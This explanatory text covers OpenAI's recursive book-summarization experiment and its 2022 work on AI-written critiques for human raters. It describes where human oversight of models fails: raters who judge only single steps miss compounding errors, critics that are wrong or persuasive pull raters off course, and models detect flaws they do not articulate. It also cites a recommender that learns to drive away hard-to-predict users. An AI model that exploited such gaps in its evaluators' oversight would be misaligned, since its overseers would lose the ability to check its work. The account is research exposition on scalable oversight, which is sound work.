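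The tree also lets a reader trace a claim in the final summary back to the lines it came from, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) lists as one of the method's main advantages. The play is only an illustration, because the works on the web page were all in GPT-3's original training data. To test the model, the researchers used books published in 2020, which were not in that data.

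### What the raters did

Many of the raters had worked on the Reddit experiment, and OpenAI again paid them by the hour. They wrote demonstrations (example summaries for the model to imitate) and compared pairs of the model's summaries. A second rater often commented in detail on the first one's work, and the first could reply.

The instructions listed three main criteria. A summary should cover what is important and leave out trivial details, be accurate, and make sense to someone who has not read the passage. A fourth criterion, abstraction, meant describing larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. It applied mainly at the higher levels, and raters decided for themselves how much weight to give it.

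Wu and colleagues also changed the instructions to deal with the preference for longer summaries that had complicated the Reddit results. If one summary was 100 tokens long and the other 200, they asked raters to imagine that each writer had been given exactly that budget, and to choose the summary that made better use of it. They report that length then had no significant effect on judgments of quality, so they did not need to correct for it.

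In composition tasks, raters judged each summary only against the summaries it was based on. If a leaf summary named the wrong man as the murderer, a summary one level up that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues considered having raters judge how well a summary covered its whole part of the book, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original text when those were confusing or contradicted one another. They thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors, but decided against it because GPT-3 could take in so little text, and because it would have complicated the software and made the raters' work harder.

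### Training from the bottom up

Training followed the Reddit procedure of behavioral cloning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The researchers repeated the last two stages many times with new comparisons, starting each round of reinforcement learning from the latest cloned model. When they tried continuing from the previous round's policy, its writing became repetitive, and at one point it strongly tended to open summaries by saying that some character "reflects".

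Wu and colleagues began by training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, because composition tasks depend on the summaries below them. Paying someone to judge a summary of incoherent summaries wastes money, and the judgments are less reliable, since raters agreed with one another less often when they found the input incoherent. Once the summaries of those passages looked reasonable, the team added the composition task directly above them, and later moved on to the whole tree. The team had no formal rule for when to move on and did so when it judged the model good enough.

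For much of the project, this meant they did not have to run the model over entire books. The opening passages and the one composition task above them cover only about a twentieth of an average book. A policy trained on that part alone summarized whole books about as well as policies trained on the full tree.

Wu and colleagues list two mistakes from the early stage. Raters worked through a book's opening passages in one sitting, which saved time but meant they had read pages the model had not seen when it wrote the summaries. The passages were also too long. At about 600 tokens, they were longer than any of the Reddit posts, and the reward model worked less well on them. The researchers think they would have seen signs of progress much sooner with shorter passages.

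#### One task, one reward

In reinforcement learning, an episode is a stretch of activity over which a model collects reward. OpenAI described each episode in the Reddit experiment as summarizing one post and receiving one reward. Wu and colleagues likewise treated each task in the tree as a separate episode. The policy summarized several passages in a row, and these leaf summaries served as context for later passages and then as input to a composition task. But the reward for the composition task did not count toward the leaf summaries in training.

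Suppose a doctor puts a pistol in his bag in one passage and shoots someone six passages later. A leaf summary that leaves out the pistol may get a high reward, because nothing in that passage shows that the pistol matters. The summary one level up then includes the shooting but not the doctor packing the pistol. If that higher-level summary scores badly as a result, the leaf summary's reward stays the same, so the policy does not learn to mention the pistol.

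The researchers chose this arrangement because raters had judged individual tasks, so the reward model could score those. They left open whether longer episodes would work better. The policy would then train on inputs more like those it receives when summarizing a real book. But the same amount of computing would cover fewer books, and the reward model would have to score summaries less like those it was trained on.

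#### A model that changes its own inputs

Training on a tree also changes the inputs to the composition tasks. Raters write and compare composition summaries using leaf summaries from the best model at the time, and the policy trains on that data. Training changes how the policy writes, so when it summarizes a book by itself, it has to combine leaf summaries that differ from those it trained on. For example, if the older model listed events one by one and the new one writes smoother summaries with fewer names, the new one has had no practice combining summaries like its own. Another round of training changes the leaf summaries again.

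Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their main example is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They worry that a learning algorithm may learn to do the second without anyone intending it. The book policy had little incentive to do anything comparable, because it received one reward per task and gained nothing by making its later tasks easier. In Wu and colleagues' work, the shift caused errors, and it was worse later in a book and especially higher in the tree.

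They did not measure how large the effect was, but they found that extra training on leaf tasks generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1, which supports training from the bottom up. This finding is weak evidence that the shift did harm, however, because better leaf summaries would improve the summaries above them even if it did none.

### The cost of a judgment

Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarize it, while a single task in the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes. The estimate of a fifty-fold saving comes from dividing 13 hours into 15-minute tasks, which gives 52. The team collected about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. At 15 minutes each, these would take 25,000 hours, enough to read and summarize about 1,900 books. Wu and colleagues put the upper limit at 2,000. The number of books could be much lower, because raters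 could also complete a set of three comparisons in 10 to 15 minutes.

The fifty-fold figure is based on a rater reading a new book for every label, but someone who has finished a novel could write or compare several summaries of it. The researchers tried asking for several summaries of the same book and found it hard to get ones that really differed. They accept that a better-run attempt might save a lot of time. They did not report trying the same with comparisons. That could save more time, since a rater can judge a second pair of summaries without rereading the book, but the ratings would still come from far fewer books.

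Ready-made summaries were no substitute, because study guides such as SparkNotes cover only hundreds of well-known books, and one dataset the researchers cite has 439. The researchers also doubted that a model could learn the task in a single step, because it would have to work out which parts of a very long text had led to each sentence of the summary, but they did not test this. For the final evaluation, they did have two people read each of 40 books, which at 12 hours a book comes to at least 960 hours.

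#### Writing summaries or comparing them

Within the tree, raters' time could go into writing demonstrations or comparing summaries. For a leaf task, the researchers estimated 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. A demonstration thus takes 6.5 minutes and a single comparison 4. The saving is larger if the rater makes three comparisons after one reading:

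2.5 / 3 + 1.5 ≈ 2.3 minutes per comparison

In practice it was even less, about 1.8 minutes, probably because the three comparisons usually covered every pair from only three summaries, A, B and C, so there was less to read. This also makes the comparisons slightly less informative, because a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C. Three summaries can be ranked in six ways, so the three answers together carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, compared with 3 bits for unrelated comparisons.

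A written summary carries far more information than a comparison, potentially thousands of bits, so comparisons are not obviously a better use of raters' time. The Reddit experiment had not settled this, so Wu and colleagues tested it on the opening passages of books, using the 6-billion-parameter model and the same raters for both tasks. A policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations alone. A policy trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. The advantage is greater per hour of raters' time, because comparisons are faster to make. The first demonstrations are worth collecting, but additional ones help less and less, and after 10,000 to 20,000, comparisons are much more efficient. The test covered only leaf tasks, where raters could read the whole source.

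### How the method relates to the 2018 proposals

Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who had led the papers proposing iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling respectively, managed the book project. Wu and colleagues describe their method as a special case of iterated amplification that splits the task in a fixed way and starts training on the leaf tasks. It also counts as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher ones.

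The fixed split is the biggest simplification. In iterated amplification, somebody has to decide which smaller questions would help. Wu and colleagues give the example of a research report on ways to limit climate change. A sensible first step is to ask for a list of the most promising measures, and only then can anyone ask how effective it would be to reduce food waste. Choosing such questions takes judgment that a model would have to learn, while cutting a book into passages does not. Christiano and colleagues had also used hard-coded splits in their toy problems, so the book project brought no new evidence on whether models or people can learn to split up difficult tasks. It went beyond that earlier work by using real raters and long, messy texts.

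The two methods also use the split differently. Iterated amplification uses it only to produce training data, and the finished model answers in one step, possibly by a quite different method. The book model needs the tree for every summary. Training it to summarize a book in one step would have required a model that could take in the whole book, and would have saved little computation, since most of the computation is in the leaf tasks.

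The book project gives raters less varied help than recursive reward modeling would. Leike and colleagues imagined an assistant that would examine several aspects of a novel for the person judging it. In the book project, the only help is more summaries, written by the same kind of model that the rater is judging. The tree includes every page of the book, but a rater at height 1 or above learns only what the lower summaries include, so the help doesn't meet Leike and colleagues' requirement that it cover every aspect of the work.

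A small trial gives an idea of how much this can leave out. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and reran the tree for each one, adding the question to every task. The model was meant to answer the question if it could, and otherwise to summarize whatever was relevant. By their own count, 29 of the final texts contained the correct answer, compared with 10 of the ordinary summaries. Adding the question kept more of the useful details, but it meant processing the whole book or script again each time.

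Later researchers have relaxed both restrictions, mainly to get better results from long texts. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, describe splitting and merging as a common technique for texts of more than 100,000 tokens, and warn that repeated merging can amplify invented details. They added relevant passages from the original to the merging steps, much as Wu and colleagues had wanted to let raters look back at the book. With Llama 3.1 models, this consistently improved summaries of legal and narrative texts. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, dropped the fixed split. Their models write code to search a long input, decide how to divide it, and call themselves on the pieces, which lets them handle inputs more than ten times longer than they could take in at once. But a model that chooses its own pieces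 does not produce the uniform small tasks that let Wu and colleagues' raters check any step in about 15 minutes.

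## 2021: What the book summaries got right and what the ratings missed

During training, raters scored only individual steps of the summarization tree. To learn how good the finished summaries were, Wu and colleagues had to pay people to read the full books, which their training method had not required.

### Forty new books, two readers each

The researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers. Thirty-four were fiction, such as *Mexican Gothic* and *The Midnight Library*, and six were nonfiction, including Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. Two raters read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then scored each other's summaries and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Raters agreed nearly 80% of the time about the relative quality of the models' summaries.

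The evaluation compared three kinds of training at both model sizes: behavioral cloning alone, reinforcement learning on the opening passages and the composition task above them, and reinforcement learning on the whole tree. Each policy wrote three summaries of every book. Over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter policy scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. Nearly four in five scored 4 or below, and the policy's average was far below the human one.

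Wu and colleagues published an example summary for each overall score from 2 to 6. For each score, they picked a novel at random from those for which one of their policies had produced a summary with that score, so the examples show what each score meant but not how common it was.

| Novel | Policy's summary, overall | Policy's summary, accuracy | Best human-written summary, overall | Cloned model's summary, overall |
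|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| *Transcendent Kingdom* | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| *The Vanishing Half* | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| *Big Summer* | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| *Dear Edward* | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 1.0 |

*In an Instant* follows Finn, who dies in a car crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. The policy's summary omits her. In it, her best friend Mo dies in the crash instead, but later appears at a wedding, where she sends someone over to dance with her mother. Raters still gave this summary 4.5 for abstraction, compared with 3.0 for the best human-written one, so a summary can score well for describing larger themes while getting the story wrong. The summary of *Big Summer*, a murder mystery, breaks off with the killer pointing a gun at someone.

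A reader can see that something is wrong with both summaries without opening the books, but someone who had not read *Dear Edward* would have no reason to suspect a mistake in the policy's summary of it. In that summary, a boy named Edward, the only survivor of a plane crash, gets a letter from a man called Mark, who has left him $7.3 million in his will. The human-written summary lists Mark among the passengers on the plane, and his brother passes the money on to Edward. The mistake is small enough that raters who knew the novel gave the policy's summary 6 for accuracy.

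The cloned model's summary of *Dear Edward* keeps repeating one sentence about the boy's fame. On average, the large policies trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly higher than the large cloned model, even though the researchers tried the cloned models at three levels of randomness and reported the best scores. The gap was smaller for the 6-billion-parameter models. But the reinforcement learning policies were trained on much more data, so the comparison doesn't show which method makes better use of raters' work.

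The test on opening passages is a fairer comparison because both methods used the same number of labels. Reinforcement learning did better, and its labels took less of the raters' time. At the speeds the researchers report, its 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons take about 1,380 hours, compared with about 2,170 hours for the other method's 20,000 demonstrations.

### How good steps add up to a poor summary

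Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries in any of the individual tasks. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, since the score for a whole book reflects errors from every level of the tree. The ratings during training could not reflect all of these errors, because above the lowest level a rater checked each summary only against the lower-level summaries it was based on, and had to treat any mistake in those as part of the story.

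The 116-word summary of *Romeo and Juliet* contains a mistake that could have arisen this way. In the summary, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, while in the play he means to kill himself. The likely source is a speech in which he tells the poison that they are going "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee." A rater reading the scene could have corrected this. But if the summary of that scene already named the wrong victim, a rater one level up would have had to mark down any summary that got the play right, because the text she was checking against did not support it.

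Omissions accumulate too. In an average book, a detail has to get through four rounds of summarizing to reach the final text. As an illustration, suppose that each step keeps an important detail with probability 0.8, whatever happened at the other steps. The chance that the detail survives all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. At each step, a rater would see a summary that kept four-fifths of the important details in its input, which looks like decent work. To give a detail a 90% chance of reaching the final summary, each step would have to keep it about 97% of the time. A book eight times as long would need one more step, and the 41% would fall to 33%.

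The same arithmetic applies to false statements. If each of four steps makes errors in 5% of the statements it passes on, and later steps never correct them, about 19% of the statements in the final summary are wrong. A rater who checks the last step against its input would find errors in only 5% of them.

Real losses are less regular than this. If a leaf summary gives a death its own sentence, later summaries will probably keep it, while a passing remark will probably disappear at once, and often should. The illustration also does not show how large the losses were in practice, which Wu and colleagues did not measure step by step. They recognized that judging each summary against the whole part of the book it covered would have made the reward at the top of the tree the "true" reward, but they had decided against doing so. The reward they used measured only how well the last step had gone.

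Stronger models have not solved the problem. Ou and Lapata tested the method on 194 books published after 2022, averaging about 133,000 tokens. With the smaller of their two models, supplying passages from the book alongside the intermediate summaries hardly changed the automatic scores for consistency with the source. When they removed the intermediate summaries and merged only the passages, one of these scores rose by about 10 points in two of the three versions. That would be expected if the intermediate summaries carry the errors, but such scores may also favor text that stays close to the original wording. The intermediate summaries still helped cover the whole book, and the version that most often did best kept them and added key sentences from the source.

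### What a single passage cannot show

Even the leaf ratings could miss errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance with her, but the policy had only the passage and some earlier summaries, and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A rater with the same passage and summaries could easily make the same mistake and reward the error, even after reading the whole passage.

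Mystery novels cause a related problem, because a detail that looks trivial in chapter 2 may turn out to matter in chapter 30. Wu and colleagues also describe a case that may be harder. A novelist can show love or resentment growing through small signs in many chapters, each too slight to belong in a summary of its chapter. The policy writes the final summary from earlier summaries, so it can miss one of the book's most prominent themes even when every earlier summary is accurate and sensible. The researchers thought a model that learned how to split up a book might avoid some mistakes of context, but they were less sure it would recover a theme like this.

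The raters who had read the 40 books complained most that the policies mixed up characters. The policies attributed actions to the wrong people, got relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or the author. The summary of *Transcendent Kingdom* gives the impression that two young men die of heroin overdoses. One is the narrator's brother "Buzz", who dies three months after his parents arrive in America, and the other is Nana, a basketball player. In the human-written summary, only Nana dies of an overdose. He is the narrator's brother, and he becomes addicted after an injury in high school. Ambiguous pronouns and long stretches of dialogue made such confusion worse, and joining separate summaries probably did too.

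The next most serious complaint was that the policies picked out scattered details and missed the point of the book. One summary of *A Promised Land* never mentioned Obama's presidency, though the best-rated summary from a reinforcement learning policy opens with his 2008 election victory. Part of this variation came from the random choice of where to cut the book. The policies also tended to leave out the rules of invented worlds, which made some summaries of fantasy and science fiction hard to follow. They gave too much space to early chapters and handled flashbacks badly.

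Summaries of nonfiction were rated higher than summaries of fiction, although the training books were mostly fiction. The six nonfiction books ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th out of 40 by average rating. *Caste*, a work of history and the only book the raters considered to have no plot, came second. Wu and colleagues call these rankings weak evidence that novels are harder to summarize. One possible reason is that a chapter of history is more likely than a chapter of a novel to make sense by itself.

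### Why training on the whole tree did not help

The final summaries often read like lists of events. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on its opening part alone, and the last large whole-tree policy was noticeably worse than the one before it, even though more reinforcement learning at the top of the tree should in theory have taught the policy to turn such a list into a coherent account.

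Wu and colleagues considered several explanations. They had done little tuning of the largest models' training settings because of the compute required. The input summaries were worse higher up the tree, which probably made raters' comparisons there less reliable. The mix of tasks may also have been wrong, since only about a third of the tasks in whole-tree training were leaf tasks, compared with nine-tenths in a real book. The best whole-tree policy had indeed become worse at the lower tasks and better at the higher ones.

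None of this explains the last policy's decline well. It scored lower at every level, so it had probably not just traded quality at the bottom of the tree for quality at the top. The researchers suspected the reinforcement learning stage, because the cloned model and the reward model used to train the policy had not become noticeably worse on the lower tasks. They could not rule out a bug or bad luck in a single run.

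This failure limits what the experiment can show about oversight. Feedback on summaries of summaries was new since the Reddit experiment, but adding such feedback from the upper levels brought no measurable gain. Feedback on the first composition task may have helped, but its contribution is unknown because none of the three kinds of training evaluated used leaf tasks alone.

### Tests that needed no readers

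Wu and colleagues also tried two public benchmarks, which required no one to read the books. The first, *BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), paired out-of-copyright novels, plays and stories from Project Gutenberg with summaries from online study guides. On the 46 books in the test set, the two large policies had ROUGE-1 scores of 41.5 and 43.2 out of 100, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier model that wrote summaries in its own words. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words by meaning and runs from −1 to 1, both large policies scored 0.18 and the earlier model scored 0.06.

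These were the best results on BookSum at the time, but they are weak evidence of quality. Kryściński and colleagues call ROUGE inadequate for summaries worded so freely, and they suspect that BERTScore is also unsuitable for long ones. The earlier models were easy to beat because they could not process whole chapters. They had summarized each paragraph separately, and the researchers had joined the summaries with the highest model confidence. The benchmark also did not test the last step of the book method. The final summaries were much shorter than the study guides' summaries, so Wu and colleagues submitted the summaries from one level below, joined together.

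Kryściński and colleagues hired people to judge the earlier models' summaries. The judges scored summaries of single paragraphs for fluency, coherence, relevance and factuality. They scored summaries of chapters and books only for fluency and coherence, because judging relevance and factuality would have meant reading the source, which took too long. The benchmark therefore had the same gap as the ratings in the upper part of the tree.

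GPT-3 may also have learned the BookSum texts during its original training. Wu and colleagues could not rule this out, though after inspecting the trees they believed that the summaries mostly followed the books. The policy did use some information from its earlier training. When they renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, including the villain Voldemort, the policy still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". Choosing books from 2020 did not fully solve the problem. One of the 40 books was a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and a rater noticed that a summary included characters from the trilogy who are not in the prequel.

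The second benchmark tests whether a summary contains the answers to questions about the story. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) collected 46,765 questions about books and film scripts, such as how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II* (he is her son). The question writers saw only plot summaries from Wikipedia, not the books or scripts. This made the work affordable and kept them from asking about the wording of a single page.

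Wu and colleagues gave their summaries to a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters and compared its answers with the reference answers. The answers had a ROUGE-L score of 21.0 out of 100 when the model used the summaries from one level below the top, but only 18.5 when it used the final summary alone, so the last step had removed some useful information. The best earlier system scored 32.0. OpenAI amended its claim about the benchmark after learning that others had achieved better results.

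The researchers then had GPT-3 itself answer the questions without a summary. It beat every earlier system on three of the four measures and nearly matched the best on the fourth. Its training data probably included text about many of these stories, such as their Wikipedia pages, so a correct answer from it is weak evidence that a summary is good. The smaller question-answering model gives better evidence, because the researchers also ran it without summaries and could measure how much the summaries added. But a version of GPT-3 wrote those summaries, and it may have included facts from its training rather than from the text.

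The researchers read 100 final summaries themselves, without using the question-answering model. Ten contained a correct answer, and only another 12 contained part of it or enough to infer it. These counts are uncertain because a substantial share of the questions seemed to be about a different book from the one in the dataset.

### Ranking policies and measuring quality

Raters who had not read the book could still often tell which of two versions of a model was better by judging single steps. Before anyone scored the 40 books, such ratings had shown that the last whole-tree policy was worse than its predecessor, and the researchers had decided to use the earlier one for their other results. The levels of randomness that worked best for the cloned models on leaf tasks also worked best for whole books.

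A rater could not tell how good the chosen version was, because a summary could score well at every step and still score badly as a whole. Wu and colleagues write that their raters could "supervise and evaluate the models quickly" without reading entire books. The evidence supports the claim about supervision, since feedback that took minutes to give produced a policy that writes plausible summaries of novels. But only raters who had spent 12 hours on each book found that most of those summaries were much worse than a person's. Later researchers who wanted to measure the accuracy of book summaries also relied on people who had read the books.

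## 2022: AI-written critiques that help raters find flaws

Raters in the book project had no help spotting mistakes carried over from lower-level summaries. In its next experiment, OpenAI gave raters critiques, written comments that each point out a flaw in an answer. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write these critiques. Three of the paper's seven authors had worked on the book summaries.

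The idea depends on critiques being easier to check than to write. Suppose a summary says that soldiers took the mother, when in the story they took the father. A rater may have to read the whole story to discover the error, but if a critique points it out, she only has to find one scene. Saunders and colleagues use the same analogy with complexity theory that supports debate to argue that a person who judges objections can in theory supervise harder problems than one who judges answers alone.

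### One model that answers and criticizes

The model answered questions about texts, such as "What does the article say about things that are forbidden?", instead of summarizing them whole. Raters wrote more than 6,000 questions about roughly 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles. They chose questions that a keyword search could not answer, and usually included one on a topic the text did not cover, for which the correct answer was blank. Other answers were typically two to ten sentences long.

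One of the texts is a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. Its last words reveal that he is Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The model learned five tasks, and this story gives an example of each.

| Task | Name in the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Base task | The story is set in a medieval kingdom. |
| Judge whether an answer has a flaw | Critiqueability | Yes |
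| Describe a flaw | Critique | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game. |
| Judge whether a critique is valid and useful | Helpfulness | Yes |
| Improve the answer | Refinement | The setting is a medieval kingdom inside the video game Minecraft. |

The researchers trained the model only by behavioral cloning, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. For these questions, the model learned from about 6,000 answers, 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of critiques, along with examples of the other tasks. The researchers collected this data in rounds, so that raters could criticize answers from an earlier version of the model and then judge its critiques. For the two judging tasks, they used the probability the model gave to "yes" as the score.

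Saunders and colleagues trained a single model for every task because a separate critic might miss flaws simply by being less capable than the model that answered. They expected that a shared model would be able to point out in its critiques any mistake it could recognize when answering.

The researchers repeated the training with five models of different capability. Raters found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' answers, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. Although the better models' answers were harder to criticize, these models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers. Even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than those written by people.

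Large models could also use their critiques to improve their answers. Asking for a better answer without a critique helped too, and critiques did better than that only when the model wrote several and used the one it scored highest. An Alignment Forum post by a former colleague of the team, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, calls the improvement suggestive but too small to be decisive. In one of its examples, a critique of a summary about a cricket tournament asked for the winner, and the model added that Sri Lanka had won. The addition is correct, but whether the summary needed it depends on how long a summary should be.

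### Raters with and without critiques

To test whether critiques help people, the researchers used texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, which were longer than those in the training data. They expected critiques to help more on longer texts. Each question had three answers. The best model wrote one, and a rater wrote the other two, one honest and one misleading. The misleading answer had a flaw that was meant to be serious but hard to notice.

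Six other raters who had not seen the text each reviewed one of the three answers, either with or without critiques from the model. They wrote down as many flaws as they could find, with no time limit, and read only as much of the text as they needed. Raters who were given critiques saw eight, minus any duplicates, with the model's helpfulness score beside each. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it.

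Assisted raters recorded about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters. Most of their critiques came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They found fault with 78% of the model's own answers and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, while unassisted raters found fault with 54% and gave an average of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most concerned missing information, but assisted raters also found more inaccuracies and more serious flaws.

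Raters who saw the critiques took slightly longer, since each additional flaw they recorded took about a minute. In an earlier trial, raters found 0.74 flaws per answer without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and spent about six minutes in each case.

### Why the researchers planted flaws

Reporting more flaws does not necessarily make an evaluation better. A rater who sees eight plausible critiques may accept a few without checking them, which would raise the number of flaws she reports and lower her rating even if the answer was fine. Her own opinion of the critiques cannot show whether they helped, because they may have misled her.

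Raters report flaws that are not there even without AI help. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers compared short highlights with the longer descriptions they came from and marked any errors. Only 24% of the workers passed two attention checks. Experts examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that workers marked facts as false when they could not quickly find them in the description.

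Saunders and colleagues could measure more reliably whether raters found flaws when the answers were misleading. The person who wrote each misleading answer recorded the flaw they had planted, then checked whether other raters had found it and judged whether those raters' other critiques were valid.

| Result for misleading answers | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% (±5) | 45% (±5) |
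| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 (±0.07) | 0.96 (±0.09) |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid critiques barely fell with assistance, which suggests that raters did not accept the model's critiques indiscriminately. Both valid and invalid critiques became more numerous. The figures imply that the total rose from about 0.85 to 1.35 per answer, and the number of invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. The margins are one standard error, so the 18-point gain in finding planted flaws is about 2.5 standard errors. This is good evidence of an effect, but its size remains uncertain.

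The paper's published samples include one case where assistance helped a rater find a flaw and one where it didn't. In the first, a misleading answer about Azerbaijan said that the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents crimes by judges, although the text gave it no authority over them. The unassisted rater noticed only omissions, while the assisted rater adopted a critique pointing out this error. In the second, an answer about the Isle of Man Treasury listed some of its duties without mentioning that they were a small part of the total. Neither rater noticed this, and the assisted rater instead adopted a different critique, which the model had given a helpfulness score of 0.04.

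Assisted raters still missed 55% of the planted flaws, even with the whole text in front of them. People had designed these flaws to be hard to find, so they may differ from the mistakes models make on their own. According to the Alignment Forum post, this is the cleanest test in the paper, and critiques should also help with natural errors, though that is much harder to measure.

Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, interviewed Leike, who co-wrote the paper, about such tests. Leike described them as randomized trials in which researchers subtly damage a response, then show a rater either the original or the damaged version. He likes the method because nobody needs to know the perfect answer, only that one version is worse. He would prefer AI systems to plant the flaws, since theirs would be more like the flaws that raters will have to catch. Filan objected that someone would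 still have to distinguish real damage from apparent damage. Leike agreed that "ground truth" was too strong a term, but argued that the reason a version is worse is much easier to check than to discover.

Researchers have since used planted errors to test AI reviewers as well. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which covers a trial at the AI conference AAAI, describes inserting errors into scientific papers for this purpose. An inserted error counts only if the passage it cites matches the original file and the altered paper still compiles.

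#### When help misleads

Later work suggests that the form of the help affects how often raters accept bad advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The study focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. Some raters saw only the web searches and quotations the fact-checker had gathered. They were correct 79.3% of the time when its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help, and did no worse than raters without help when it was wrong. Also showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly reduced it when the verdict was wrong.

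The benefit also faded with practice, until raters did no better with the evidence than without it. Versions that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A critique is more like a verdict than raw evidence, so Saunders and colleagues' raters might have fared worse with a critic that was wrong more often or more persuasively. The team tried adding supporting quotations to critiques, which did not help raters find more flaws but saved them a little under a minute. Highlighting words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

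Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still recommends showing raters critiques written by models. It warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a person judge.

### The comparison experiment that the team abandoned

Reward models learn from comparisons, so the most direct test of critiques is whether they help raters choose the better of two answers. The team tried this first, and critiques did make raters faster, unlike in the later experiment. To measure accuracy, the researchers checked whether critiques brought a single rater closer to the combined judgment of five unassisted raters, which they used as the standard.

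Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written critiques produced a small one that could have been due to chance. Getting a clear result would have taken far more ratings, so the team dropped the experiment and asked raters to look for flaws instead.

A rough calculation shows why the effect was so hard to see. Suppose that each unassisted rater picks the better answer 75% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority vote of five raters, which serves as the standard, is then right about 90% of the time. If critiques increase a single rater's accuracy from 75% to 80%, her agreement with the standard rises only from about 70% to 74%. The researchers would need around 1,000 comparisons for a difference of this size to reach two standard errors. Each comparison would require seven raters, with five to set the standard, one to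 judge with critiques and one to judge without them.

If most people overlook a certain kind of flaw, the majority will endorse the flawed answer no matter how many raters there are, and an assisted rater who catches the flaw will count as wrong. The test therefore penalizes critiques for helping in the cases where raters most need help. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the person who wrote the answer knows what is wrong with it.

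### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

Critiques can only help with flaws that the model puts into words. A model might assign a high probability to an answer being flawed, yet write a critique that doesn't identify the flaw. To find out how often this happens, Saunders and colleagues compared how well the same model generates answers, tells good ones from bad, and writes critiques.

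They put all three on one scale by asking how good an answer each ability would produce:

- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the quality when the model writes two answers to the same question and the researchers keep the one that it scores as less likely to be flawed.
- C is the quality when the model writes a critique of each of the two answers, a person judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

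This is best-of-two sampling, the smallest version of the best-of-n method from the Reddit experiment. The generator–discriminator gap is D − G, the generator–critique gap is C − G, and the critique–discriminator gap is D − C. Both answers need to be to the same question, because otherwise a discriminator could do well just by recognizing which questions are hard.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are sound and half are flawed. A single answer is sound half the time, so G is 0.50. Of all possible pairs of answers, a quarter contain two sound answers, a quarter contain two flawed ones, and half contain one of each. Only the mixed pairs give the model a chance to choose well. If its scores favor the sound answer in 80% of them, then

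D = 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.65

Now suppose that the model's critiques identify the real flaw in 40% of the flawed answers, and that the person rejects every complaint about a sound one. In the other 60% of mixed pairs, the critiques give no reason to prefer either answer, and a coin toss picks the sound one half the time. The sound answer therefore wins in 40% + 30% = 70% of mixed pairs, and

C = 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.60

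The critique–discriminator gap is 0.05. It comes from cases where the model's score identified the bad answer but its critique didn't show the person what was wrong.

For the real summaries, D and C were both higher than G, so both scores and critiques helped to select better answers. D was also higher than C by about the same amount for all the models, so although larger models wrote better critiques, their critiques did not catch up with their ability to discriminate. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that the models "know about" some problems that they cannot or do not articulate.

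That reading is plausible, but Saunders and colleagues offer another. A discriminator might recognize the writing style of a particular rater whose answers tend to have flaws. It could then pick the better answer without detecting any specific mistake, and would have nothing to explain in a critique. The measurements also depend on raters' judgments of which answers are good, and the assistance experiment had shown how much raters miss.

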